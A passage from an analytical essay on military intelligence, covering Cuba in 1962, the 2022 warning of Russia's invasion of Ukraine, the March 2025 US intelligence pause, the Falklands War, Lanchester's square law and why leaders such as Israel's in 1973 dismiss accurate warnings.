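The photographs also helped Kennedy win allied support. He could show them to other governments because the U-2 had been public knowledge since the Soviets shot one down in 1960, whereas Britain had to hide what it learned from Ultra during the Second World War. On 20 October, Kennedy told his advisers that until then he had lacked evidence that would convince other governments.

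Kennedy's concessions, along with force and photographs, help explain the outcome. He publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove about fifteen American Jupiter missiles from Turkey in 1963. His administration hid the missile agreement so well that it remained an unconfirmed rumour for nearly three decades. Leaving it out makes the outcome look like a simple Soviet retreat under pressure.

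Both leaders were also afraid of losing control. Khrushchev's order of 27 October suggests that he was worried about his own commanders. Kennedy had a reserve plan for the UN secretary-general to propose a public exchange of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, which would have hurt Kennedy politically. Records released later, as the National Security Archive describes, made him look much more willing to trade to avoid war than earlier accounts had suggested.

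Kennedy might have been able to end the crisis with fewer concessions. On 26 October Khrushchev privately suggested withdrawing the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and he asked for the removal of the American missiles in Turkey only the next day. American negotiators at the Washington conference in 1921 had read Japan's minimum terms in a telegram, but Kennedy could not learn Khrushchev's from aerial photographs. Holding out for the first offer would have meant relying on a guess about Khrushchev's intentions, which the September estimate had already misjudged.

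## Accurate warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021 American and British intelligence agencies forecast that Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, would invade Ukraine. Many European officials thought the risk was too great for him, just as American analysts had thought in September 1962 that Khrushchev would not risk putting missiles in Cuba. Publishing the forecast did not stop Putin, and Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. American analysts also expected Kyiv, the Ukrainian capital, to fall within days, but Russia never captured it.

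### What Washington and London knew

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021, then said it would withdraw them. In July Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Russia and Belarus held a large military exercise in September, and British officials noticed that important Russian units stayed in Belarus afterwards with big stocks of ammunition, according to Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner's (2024) *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*.

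In mid-October President Joe Biden's advisers showed him what they believed was the Russian plan, based on intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, reconstructs the briefing from officials' later accounts. Under the plan, Russia would attack in winter, when the ground was frozen. Two forces would come from the north and take Kyiv in a few days, while Russian military intelligence eliminated President Volodymyr Zelensky and installed a friendly government. A third force would advance west to the river Dnieper, and a fourth would attack from Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014.

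American intelligence was less sure whether Putin had made up his mind. In early November Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to warn Putin that Washington knew what he was preparing. Burns came home believing that Putin had decided to attack. But in December Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the intelligence showed that Putin had not yet decided. Biden did not say he was convinced of Putin's decision until the last week before the invasion.

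The date of the invasion was even harder to predict. Officials expected an attack on 20 January and then on 16 February, but none came on either day. An army already in position needs only a few hours' notice to attack, and many Russian field commanders had not seen the war plan, so spying on them could not have revealed the day. Estonia's foreign intelligence service instead forecast when Russia would be ready to attack, and correctly put this in the second half of February.

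### Who doubted the warning

Biden told the French, German, Italian and British leaders about the intelligence at a summit in Rome at the end of October. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO countries. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed with her, but French and German officials replied that Russia had too few troops in place to occupy Ukraine.

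General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his analysts had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but Putin did not expect it. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

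Many allies also remembered that in 2003 the United States and Britain had justified invading Iraq with intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The same two governments were now asking allies to trust their intelligence again. Everyone could see the Russian troops, but, as in 1941, massed troops could be meant for blackmail or invasion. The two governments withheld some of their evidence to protect their sources, and Washington was most reluctant to share the intercepts and reports from human sources that might have settled the question.

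Sullivan therefore stopped trying to convince the doubters outright. He recalls in LRT's *Only Brits and Balts were onboard* (2022) telling them that Washington would take diplomacy seriously if they would take planning seriously. They could plan without agreeing that an attack was likely, much as an alert at Pearl Harbor could have made sense even if Manila was the likelier target.

Zelensky's doubts are harder to judge, because he had reasons to play down the danger even if he believed in it. Talk of war was frightening investors, at an estimated cost of more than $15 billion, and he feared that a full mobilisation would let Putin claim Ukraine was provoking a fight. He said afterwards that if he had spread chaos before the invasion, people would have fled and the Russians would have "devoured" the country. But an adviser close to him said that he himself had thought until the last moment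 that Putin was bluffing.

Ukrainian officials disagreed. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly in November 2021 that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February. Valery Zaluzhny, the commander-in-chief, wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance. Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed separatists since 2014. They thought that the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion and that the terrain there was bad for an offensive.

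On 12 January Burns had told Zelensky that the Russians would drive south on Kyiv from Belarus and seize Hostomel airport, just outside the city. Ukraine still prepared mainly for an attack elsewhere. When the invasion began, the Russians outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by twelve to one and took Hostomel's defenders by surprise. Ukrainian counter-attacks then kept them from using the airport as a base for taking Kyiv. Jones gives American intelligence some of the credit for this.

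### Making the intelligence public

Governments had published intelligence before, as Kennedy did with the photographs of Cuba, but seldom so much or so quickly. White House staff told the intelligence agencies which secrets they wanted to use, and the agencies decided what they could release without revealing how they had obtained it. The first release was a deliberate leak to the *Washington Post*.

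| Date | What the United States disclosed |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops |
| 14 January 2022 | Russian operatives were in place to stage a fake attack on their own side in eastern Ukraine |
| 20 January | Russia was recruiting Ukrainian officials, four of whom Washington named, to take over the government |
| 28 January | Russia was moving blood supplies and building field hospitals near the border |
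| 3 February | Russia was planning a fake video of a massacre, with corpses and actors playing mourners |

The report about blood was especially useful evidence of Russia's intent to invade. Stored blood soon spoils and does little to make a threat more frightening, whereas tanks can intimidate an opponent even if no one means to use them. Outsiders could check some of the other claims because private companies were selling satellite images of the Russian camps. The disclosures are also the best evidence that the warning was as good as officials now say. Most of the inside accounts come from people describing their own success, but they could not have changed the published forecasts after the invasion.

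Biden's officials wanted to persuade doubtful allies and to expose false excuses for war before Russia could use them. In 2014 Russia had seized Crimea with soldiers in unmarked uniforms while Western governments were still working out what was happening. The officials also hoped to deter Putin. A State Department spokesman said on 3 February 2022 that the purpose was to "dissuade" Russia.

The disclosures failed to deter the invasion. Putin had lost some secrecy, but he did not need much, because Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight. That left the threat of economic sanctions, which Putin thought Russia could survive. The political scientist Bettina Renz, whom Jones cites, argues that the West had no real strategy for deterring an invasion, so its failure is weak evidence about deterrence in general. That seems fair, but it also means that no strong threat backed the disclosures.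 American officials were even telling reporters that Russia could overwhelm Ukraine's army fairly quickly, which supported Putin's optimism.

Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, believed that exposing the plan had at least delayed the attack, and Jones thinks this likely, but the evidence is weak. If no attack comes on the day officials forecast, the forecast may have been wrong, though they will be tempted to think they postponed the attack. Putin was also waiting to hear that his forces were ready.

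It is just as hard to know how many pretexts the disclosures spoiled. If Russia did not carry out a plot that Washington had exposed, the exposure may have stopped it, Russia may have dropped the plan for other reasons, or the report may have been wrong. Russia kept inventing provocations. In the last days before the invasion, it blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the Donbas and accused it of preparing a radioactive incident. The disclosures probably made foreign governments less likely to believe such stories, but Putin still had an excuse to invade.

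The warning's effect on allied support is clearer. It strengthened the case in London for giving Ukraine anti-tank missiles before the war, which proved very useful. NATO governments had months to prepare sanctions, so they could agree on them within days of the invasion. Without the warning they would surely still have reacted, but probably later and with more argument about who had started the war.

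Gustafson and colleagues see a danger in repeating the method. It restored the reputation of American and British intelligence because the main forecast came true. Since then, officials have sometimes published reports they had only low or medium confidence in, just to get ahead of Putin. A few conspicuous mistakes could make the next accurate warning as hard to believe as this one was.

### Why the forecast of the fighting was wrong

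Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled foreign officials telling him that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. The Americans reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Before the invasion, American officials estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers might die in it. By August 2023 they privately put the number of Russian dead at 120,000. The first estimate was for a short war, and expecting one was the main mistake.

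A spy or an intercepted call can reveal a decision to invade before the invasion begins, because people discuss it, write plans and move supplies. But no spy could have found out how well the Ukrainians would fight, since that depended on what hundreds of thousands of people would do under attack and on whether Zelensky would stay in Kyiv. American intelligence learned that Russian leaders thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. This was excellent evidence of what Putin expected, but it was a poor guide to the outcome because the Russian leaders did not know how well the Ukrainians would fight either.

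The French had made the opposite mistake. They understood better than the Americans how costly the war would be, but they assumed that Putin understood it too. A better forecast would have separated the war's likely cost from Putin's estimate of it, and concluded that he would probably attack because he wrongly expected an easy victory.

Analysts can count tanks and aircraft in photographs, but they cannot judge training, morale or the quality of command that way. General Scott Berrier, the head of American military intelligence, admitted that his doubts about Ukraine's will to fight were "a bad assessment". Gustafson and colleagues suspect that the sudden collapse of the Afghan government in August 2021 had made analysts wary of optimism about another American partner. The United States also seems to have known less about Ukraine's forces than about Russia's. Some critics argue that overrating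 Russia did practical harm, because Western governments could have sent more weapons sooner if they had not expected Ukraine's army to lose quickly.

Intentions can be as hard to predict as fighting power. Israel misjudged its enemies' intentions before the attacks of 1973 and 2023. The Americans judged Russia's intentions correctly in 2021 because they had sources close to the Russian leadership.

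Russia had good sources in Ukraine too, including agents in its government and security service, but planned the invasion badly. Russian commanders choose a plan and then have their staff work out how to carry it out, whereas NATO staff officers study the enemy and help the commander choose. Russian intelligence surveys had found that many Ukrainians were unhappy with their government, and Putin apparently took this to mean that they would not defend it. The army brought supplies for about four days, and some soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. Nick Reynolds, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, called the result "a catastrophic failure to understand Ukrainian society".

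### Intelligence shared during the war

The CIA had been working with Ukrainian intelligence since soon after 2014, and together they had built 12 secret bases near the Russian border. After the invasion, the Americans sent Ukraine reports on Russian movements through a secure portal, usually within an hour of receiving them. They also told Ukraine when to move its air defences, which helped to prevent Russia from controlling the sky.

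From the spring of 2022, American and allied officers in Wiesbaden, Germany, helped Ukraine find and choose targets. They gave Ukraine each target's coordinates and priority but did not say how they had found it. Lawyers worried that the United States might become a party to the war, so the officers called the targets "points of interest". The arrangement became more important when Ukraine received HIMARS. These American rocket launchers can hit a command post or ammunition store far behind the front, but they are of little use without the target's accurate location.

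At first the Americans would not help with attacks on Russian territory, but they relaxed this rule as the war went on. CIA officers helped plan Ukraine's September 2024 drone attack on a munitions depot at Toropets, in Russia. They described the depot's weak points, calculated how many drones Ukraine would need and plotted the drones' routes around Russian defences.

The course of the war alone cannot show how much American intelligence contributed to Ukraine's defense, because weapons, training and money arrived along with it. Some military writers say Ukraine could not have withstood the invasion without the intelligence, and they may be right.

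### The pause of March 2025

In March 2025 the new Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, apparently to push Zelensky towards negotiations. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the pause from 3 to 11 March. The pause was in effect an unplanned experiment, because it removed the intelligence while the war continued.

The clearest effect was on long-range attacks. A Ukrainian officer in Kursk, a Russian border region Ukraine had partly occupied since August 2024, said he had last received American coordinates for a drone strike on 3 March, according to the Daily Herald. Another officer said that coordinates for HIMARS had stopped too. He expected the Russians to move supplies closer to the front and attack faster as a result.

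Russian forces advanced quickly in Kursk that week. Ukraine had held about 514 square miles there at its peak, and by 12 March it had lost slightly more than 70 per cent of that, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk advance?* Ukrainian soldiers described the loss of American intelligence as "especially problematic" in interviews quoted in Meduza's *Especially problematic* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *US intelligence suspension costs Ukraine hundreds of lives* (2025) relays the strongest claim, a *Time* magazine report that the pause had led to hundreds of Ukrainian deaths. The soldiers knew what intelligence they were missing, but they also wanted it restored, and they could not know how the fighting would have gone with it.

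The United States had also suspended arms deliveries, but shortages of new weapons probably explain little of what happened in the first week. Ukraine keeps stocks of ammunition and spare parts. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, expected the arms pause to take a couple of months to matter much, whereas losing the intelligence mattered at once.

A bigger problem with attributing the losses to the pause is that Ukraine had already been losing ground in Kursk for months, so the 70 per cent includes much ground lost earlier. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *ISW* (2025), judged that Russia had had enough troops there since late 2024 to drive the Ukrainians out but had given priority to eastern Ukraine. It called a direct link between the pause and the start of the collapse "unclear". Russian drones were also cutting the Ukrainian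 supply routes.

Even the link the institute could identify between the pause and the Ukrainian defeat was partly indirect. Russian officials had said they meant to inflict as much damage as possible before Ukraine began receiving intelligence again. If they timed their attacks for this reason, the pause contributed to the defeat even where the missing reports would have made no difference, and a secret pause would have done less harm than the announced one.

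The pause was also an incomplete test. The officer who had stopped receiving HIMARS coordinates said they had ended in "recent weeks", so the cut may have begun earlier for some units than for others. European intelligence services tried to fill the gap, although the Institute for the Study of War noted that Ukrainian officers had told *Time* these services could not soon replace the Americans. Early in the pause, the Ukrainian military reported little effect along the front as a whole. The return of the intelligence on 11 March was not much of a test either, because an army does not regain lost positions as soon as its information improves.

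The pause is therefore good evidence that Ukraine relied on American intelligence for precise strikes far behind the front, and that Ukraine could hold most of its line for a week without that intelligence. The pause probably made Kursk harder to defend, but Ukraine might well have lost it that spring anyway. A pause of several months would have been a much better test of how far Ukraine depended on the intelligence, but by then the missing weapons would have mattered too.

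## Whether intelligence can decide a war without superior force

Ukraine held most of its front for a week in March 2025 without American intelligence, but it could not have held any of it without soldiers. John Keegan argued more generally, in a conclusion that Warner quotes, that in war "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts".

### Keegan and Kahn

Keegan accepted that the better-informed side usually fights on better terms, but he argued that two enemies who both want a battle will eventually find each other, and that the outcome then depends on strength, courage and luck. Carr (2003), in *Only one factor among many*, summarises some of Keegan's examples. In 1798 Admiral Nelson chased a French fleet across the Mediterranean with little information and guessed its route wrongly, but when he found it he won one of the most crushing victories of the age of sail. On Crete, the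 defenders knew the German plan and still lost to troops who kept attacking despite terrible losses. Keegan thought either side could have won at Midway, and that American industry would eventually have won the war regardless.

He also thought commanders value intelligence so highly because the alternative is often attrition, in which each army tries to wear the other down first. Attrition is so awful that commanders hope good information will let them avoid it.

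David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, reached a similar conclusion in *The Rise of Intelligence* (Kahn, 2006), where he describes intelligence as "a multiplier and guider of force and determination". It helps a commander decide where to send troops and steadies his nerves, but it does nothing without the troops. Kahn points out that intelligence drove the outcome of only one of the fifteen battles that the Victorian historian Edward Creasy chose as decisive, Rome's victory over Carthage at the Metaurus in 207 BC. That count is weak evidence about later wars, because on Kahn's own account intelligence could not regularly help to win battles until armies began using radio in the First World War.

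Kahn also claims that the Allies would have won the Second World War even with the worst intelligence against an enemy with the best. This is plausible, given how much more the Allies could produce than the Axis. For the same reason, the war is a poor test of what intelligence can do when the two sides are equally strong.

Kahn thinks intelligence matters more in defence than in attack. An attacker imposes a plan on the enemy and may succeed without knowing much about him, but a defender has to wait for the blow and needs to know where it will fall. If there are two ports to attack, for example, the attacker picks one and the defender has to guess which. He finds the same pattern between the world wars. Poland broke Enigma and the United States broke Japan's main diplomatic cipher, but Hitler, who was planning to attack, never combined his half-dozen codebreaking agencies. The lack of coordination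 did him little harm until he had to guess where the Allies would land.

But attackers also need intelligence when their plan depends on a particular place or moment. Gregory Elder (2006), replying to Keegan in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how Israel prepared the air strike that opened the Six-Day War of 1967. Its agents spent two years learning where each Egyptian aircraft stood, when the pilots got up, and when senior officers would be away. Israel destroyed more than 300 of Egypt's 420 combat aircraft. At Inchon in Korea in 1950, an American naval officer tested the mud flats where marines were due to land and found that the mud would not bear their weight, so the planners changed the landing.

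### Replies to Keegan

Warner thinks Keegan's thesis is reasonable but hardly new. He could think of no working historian of intelligence who disagreed with it, and he complained that Keegan gave no source for the "conventional wisdom" he was attacking. Elder's article, published in the same journal two years after Warner's review, suggests that Keegan did have some opponents. Elder argues that intelligence can matter more than numbers or technology because it governs how commanders use their forces.

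Even so, Keegan and Elder disagree less than they seem to. Keegan allowed that intelligence might usually be necessary for victory, though not sufficient, and Elder says that intelligence alone won none of his five battles. Intelligence can change the outcome, and so be decisive, without being sufficient. Superior force is not sufficient either, since the Egyptian air force had it and still lost.

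A Hoover Institution review of Keegan's book objects to his method because anyone who divides a battle into enough separate causes will find it hard to call any one of them the most important. The reviewer also thinks some of Keegan's examples support the opposite conclusion. In the American Civil War, the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson held off much stronger Union forces in the Shenandoah Valley as long as he knew the country better than they did. Keegan takes this to show that strength wins eventually, but a weaker side may need only to delay a stronger one.

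The reviewer adds that precise weapons have made intelligence more valuable. A tank once had at best a 20 per cent chance of destroying another with a single round, but by the early 2000s it had about a 90 per cent chance. When a weapon almost always hits its target, the hard part is finding the target. The reviewer's main example is the 1991 war against Iraq, but the American-led coalition had better weapons as well as better information, so the war does not show that better information can replace better weapons.

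Warner's more serious objection is that Keegan leaves out the intelligence that national leaders use. A general on the morning of a battle has to fight with the army he has, but a government that learns something months or years ahead can build a weapon, arm a friend or look for an ally. Warner gives no examples, but several of the earlier cases fit. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum helped start the work that produced the atomic bomb, and the warning of Russia's invasion helped get anti-tank missiles to Ukraine before it began. In 1917 Britain used the Zimmermann telegram to try to bring the United States into the war, though the Americans would probably have joined that spring anyway. In each case information worked through force, as Kahn says it must, but it also affected how much force was available.

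### How information multiplies force

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat that shows how information can multiply force. Two sides have strengths A and B and are of equal quality. Everyone still fighting can aim at the enemy, so each side loses strength at a rate proportional to the other side's strength:

dA/dt = −kB

dB/dt = −kA

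B² − A² therefore stays the same throughout the fight, which is why people call this the square law. If the two sides meet all at once and fight to the end, B wins only if it is larger than A, and it then has √(B² − A²) left.

Now suppose that B's intelligence reveals where A's units are, and B can catch them in n equal parts, one after another. Each part has strength A/n, so beating it reduces B² by (A/n)². Beating all n parts reduces B² by A²/n in total. B therefore wins if:

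B > A/√n

If A has a strength of 100 and B can fight it in two equal halves, one after the other, B needs a strength of only about 71 to win. A force of 75 that fought all 100 together would be wiped out, and 66 of the enemy would survive. If the same force fought two groups of 50 in turn, it would have 56 left after the first fight and 25 after the second.

| Number of parts B can fight separately | Strength B needs to beat 100 |
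|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 9 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 |

The table also shows how quickly this gets harder as a side gets weaker. A side with half the enemy's strength has to divide the enemy into more than four parts to win, a side with a tenth has to divide it into more than a hundred, and a side with no force never wins.

This is a model rather than evidence, and real armies usually retreat long before the last man. It also assumes that B can move from one fight to the next in time and that A's units do not help each other. The result also depends on aimed fire. If both sides fire blindly into an area, equal forces lose equal numbers however they meet, and B needs more than 100 even if it fights A's units one at a time.

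The battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, another of Elder's examples, somewhat resembles the case with two parts. One German army in East Prussia faced two Russian armies, each about the same size as the German one. Russian operators often sent radio messages unencoded. The Germans learned from one message that the First Army needed at least three days to join the Second, and from another the Second Army's positions and route. They surrounded the Second Army, then turned on the First. Of about 150,000 Russians in the battle, some 30,000 were killed or wounded and 95,000 captured, while the Germans had fewer than 20,000 casualties.

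By the square law, an army with half its enemies' combined strength should not win even if it fights them one part at a time. The Germans did much better than the law predicts because they surrounded the Second Army and most of its men surrendered. The intercepts also helped with the encirclement, because they let the German commanders risk leaving the north almost undefended.

Information can also help a side unite its forces. In July 1861 the Confederates had 21,000 men at Manassas, Virginia, and 12,800 near Harpers Ferry. A Union army of nearly 36,000 was marching on Manassas from Washington. Rose Greenhow, a Confederate spy in Washington, had reported when the Union army would leave, and the second Confederate force arrived by train in time to win the battle of Bull Run. If an army's strength is proportional to the square of its numbers, the reinforcement cut the Union advantage from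 almost three to one to just over one to one.

### The Falklands War

John Ferris thinks people overrate Bletchley Park, but he told the BBC that he did not think Britain could have won the 1982 Falklands War against Argentina without GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *GCHQ files* include a decrypted Argentine signal of 28 March about scouting a beach. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, saw it on the evening of 31 March, and it was some of her first solid evidence that an invasion was coming. But the islands are about 6,800 miles from Britain, and no British force could get there in time to prevent the landing. Ferris blames this more on the government's policy than on its intelligence.

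Britain could read Argentine messages partly because Argentina used rigged Crypto AG machines. The Dutch researcher Bart Jacobs, quoted in Vumetric's *Dutch spies helped Britain's GCHQ break Argentine crypto during Falklands War* (2020), says a Dutch specialist travelled to GCHQ to explain how the machines worked. Britain nearly lost this advantage on 3 April, when the MP Ted Rowlands revealed in the House of Commons that it had been reading Argentine messages. According to a booklet by a member of GCHQ, Argentina then began changing its ciphers more often, which slowed the codebreakers but did not stop them. On 25 April the British disabled an Argentine submarine, the Santa Fe, and found on board the settings for Argentine call signs and codewords until the end of the year, which Argentina never changed.

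By the end of April a British task force with two aircraft carriers had reached the islands, and three nuclear-powered submarines were nearby. Argentina had one carrier, the cruiser General Belgrano, several ships with Exocet anti-ship missiles, and aircraft that could attack from the mainland. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the task force, believed that losing either of his carriers would end the operation.

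On 24 April the Argentine navy issued its battle plan, and the Royal Navy had a decrypted copy the next day. One part of the Argentine fleet, including the carrier, would attack from the north while the cruiser Belgrano and two destroyers approached from the south. Intelligence gave the submarine Conqueror a rough area to search for the Belgrano. Conqueror picked up the group on sonar on 30 April and followed it. After ministers changed the rules of engagement to allow the attack, Conqueror sank the Belgrano on 2 May, killing 323 men. The Argentine fleet withdrew to its coastal waters and stayed there for the rest of the war.

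The British never found the Argentine carrier, although they had read the plan. The submarine Splendid detected some of the northern ships and left them to search for the carrier. At dawn on 2 May the carrier was supposed to launch six aircraft against the British carriers, but the wind was too light for them to take off with enough bombs and fuel. The Argentine commander postponed the attack and turned his ships west. According to the GCHQ booklet, the British did not learn this until after they had sunk the Belgrano. The British were lucky with the weather, as the Americans at Midway were lucky to find a Japanese destroyer to follow.

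Good intelligence did not prevent heavy losses either. MercoPress (2020) notes that Argentine forces sank six British ships and a landing craft.

Ferris had full access to GCHQ's files on the war. His main evidence is that British commanders often knew within hours what orders their opponents had received, and understood how the Argentines had deployed at sea and on the islands. Woodward said the intelligence was worth two nuclear submarines and six frigates. He was describing a multiplier of the force he already had, since he measured the intelligence's value in additional ships.

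Ferris may well be right, because Britain had so little margin. But without the decrypts, Argentina would still have had to hit a carrier. Its planners had at first hoped for four to eight hits while losing four of their six aircraft. When light wind forced them to reduce the bomb loads, they expected only about two bombs to get through. The fleet could have tried again on a windier day, though it would still have faced British fighters, missiles and submarines. The evidence that intelligence helped drive the Argentine fleet out of the war is therefore stronger than the evidence that Britain would otherwise have lost.

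British force ended the Falklands War on land. In an intercepted signal in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* files, the Argentine commander on the islands lamented that the British had absolute superiority in the air and control of the sea. On 13 June another Argentine said of the British artillery that "their fire power has complete dominance over ours". The garrison surrendered the next day. British commanders could tell from the intercepts how close it was to collapse, but soldiers and guns had brought it to that point.

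Ferris does not think signals intelligence is always so valuable. In Vietnam, he writes, the Americans lost more from it than they gained. They used radio constantly, and North Vietnamese who understood English listened in, while the North Vietnamese used radio much less. According to Garrett-Harsch's (2021) review of his history of GCHQ, Ferris also holds that German successes in the First World War cancelled out most of Britain's. Overall, he estimates that intercepted communications can provide a decisive edge "in a large minority of cases" (quoted in Business Standard's *Powers of Sigint and Comint*, 2021).

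### Comparing the cases by force

The table sorts the main military cases by how strong the side with the information was. It leaves out the naval conferences of 1921 to 1930 because they involved no fighting. The judgments in the last column are rough.

| Case | Strength of the better-informed side | What the information changed |
|---|---|---|
| Crete, 1941 | Too weak to hold the island | Cost: heavier German losses |
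| Kyiv, 2022 | Heavily outnumbered north of the city | Perhaps the result |
| Battle of Britain, 1940 | Too few fighters for constant patrols | Probably the result |
| Egypt, summer 1942 | Close to defeat, but able to hold | Probably the result |
| Midway, 1942 | Weaker overall, about equal where it fought | Result of the battle, speed and cost of the war |
| Falklands, 1982 | Stronger at sea in some ways, but far from home | Perhaps the result |
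| El Alamein, 1942 | Clearly stronger in tanks and aircraft | Little during the battle itself |
| War against Germany after 1941 | Much stronger | Speed and cost |
| Cuba, 1962 | Much stronger around the island | Risk, and probably the terms |

Information seems most likely to change the result when the side that has it could either win or lose with the forces available. A defender with one division and two ports to guard is in this position. The defenders of Crete were more like a defender with no division, and the British at El Alamein were almost like one with a division for each port.

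The pattern is partly circular, because a battle that one side barely won tends to look evenly matched afterwards. The defence of Kyiv is also a difficult case, because Russia's own bad information probably mattered at least as much as the American warnings, since an army that expects hardly any resistance is weaker than its size would indicate.

The 1941 attacks on the Soviet Union and Pearl Harbor, two of the worst surprises, do not fit in the table because the victims either did not use the warnings or did not have enough information. Neither surprise decided who won the war. Soviet atomic espionage does not fit either, because it mainly saved time.

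Information probably or perhaps changed the results of some battles and campaigns, but the Falklands is the only case in which it may have changed the result of a whole war. A long war gives the stronger side time to recover. The United States could have replaced its carriers after a defeat at Midway, and the Allies could have returned to Egypt after losing it. In the Falklands, Britain had one task force and the southern winter was approaching, so the loss of a single carrier might have settled the war. Keegan and Kahn's argument is therefore strongest for long wars in which one side can produce far more than the other, and weaker for short wars between well-matched opponents, where the loser of one battle may have no time to fight another.

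## Why leaders reject or misuse accurate intelligence

Intelligence can make a force more effective only if its commander believes it. Stalin rejected accurate warnings in 1941, and later leaders have made similar mistakes despite having better evidence. Four scholars offer the best-known explanations, which differ mainly over how much anyone can do about the problem.

### Four explanations

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He blamed the psychology of leaders more than analysts who miss data. Betts also thought the usual remedies, such as assuming the worst or appointing a devil's advocate, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review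 of his later book, explains that even bringing analysts together in one centre has a drawback, because fewer of them then compete to find the right answer.

Most remedies also produce false alarms. Suppose an enemy attacks in 5 months out of 1,000, and a warning service raises the alarm before 90 per cent of attacks but also in 5 per cent of quiet months. It gives about 54 alarms, of which only four or five are real. A more sensitive service might catch 99 per cent of attacks but raise an alarm in 20 per cent of quiet months. It would then give about 204 alarms, of which five are real, so the leader would have much more reason to ignore them even though the service misses almost no attacks.

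Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, emphasised that people interpret new evidence in the light of what they already believe. This is sensible up to a point, since most odd reports turn out to mean nothing, but it can make almost any evidence seem to fit the belief. In a review for the CIA, he examined why its analysts had failed to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. They had assumed that the Shah would use force if the protests became dangerous enough, so his restraint reassured them.

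Enough evidence can change a leader's firm opinion, unless the leader assesses and dismisses each report separately. Suppose a leader thinks the odds are 32 to 1 against an attack, then receives five independent reports, each twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise. Together they multiply the odds of an attack by 2⁵, or 32, so an attack is now as likely as not. But a leader who considers each report separately sees odds of 16 to 1 against, dismisses the report and goes back to 32 to 1, no matter how many such reports arrive.

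*Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) explains a paradox described by Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College: the more dangerous an attack is for the attacker, the less the victim expects it, and so "the less risky it becomes". A weak side is drawn to surprise because it would lose an open fight. The strong side thinks the same plan absurd because it assumes its own forces would be ready. The plan can work only if the strong side dismisses it. The paradox helps explain who gets surprised, but it doesn't help much in deciding which seemingly absurd plans to take seriously, since most are never carried out.

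Erik Dahl is more hopeful. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he compares failures with successes and concludes that warnings work when they are precise and the decision-maker is receptive. According to Air University Press, he thinks the Americans lacked tactical intelligence before Pearl Harbor and responded poorly to what they had. He rejects the usual view that they had enough signals but lost them in the noise. But it is hard to know beforehand which leaders are receptive. If the only evidence that a leader was receptive is that he acted on the warning, the theory cannot be disproved.

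Betts would expect failures to continue after reforms, and Jervis would expect leaders to explain away even detailed evidence. Handel's paradox suggests that a strong state may be surprised by a plan it already knows about. Dahl's account implies that a precise warning should be much more effective than a general one. Israel is a good test of these predictions because enemies surprised it twice, fifty years apart, and it had studied the first surprise intensively before the second.

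### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. Israel had only small forces on the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights, and relied on having at least 48 hours' warning to call up its reserves.

Israeli military intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This belief, known as "the concept", came from good sources and had once been correct. But late in 1972 Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, decided not to wait for the aircraft. He planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, which might be enough to restart diplomacy on better terms.

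By early October 1973 the Egyptian and Syrian armies had massed at the front, King Hussein of Jordan had warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in person, and Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, still thought war unlikely and explained the Egyptian buildup as an exercise. A young intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the report on. Zeira had been right that spring, when he said Egypt would not attack and Israel took expensive precautions anyway.

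The night before the attack, Ashraf Marwan, an Israeli agent close to the Egyptian leadership, told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Meir ordered a full mobilisation in the morning, but Egypt and Syria attacked early in the afternoon, before most of the reserves could reach the front. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

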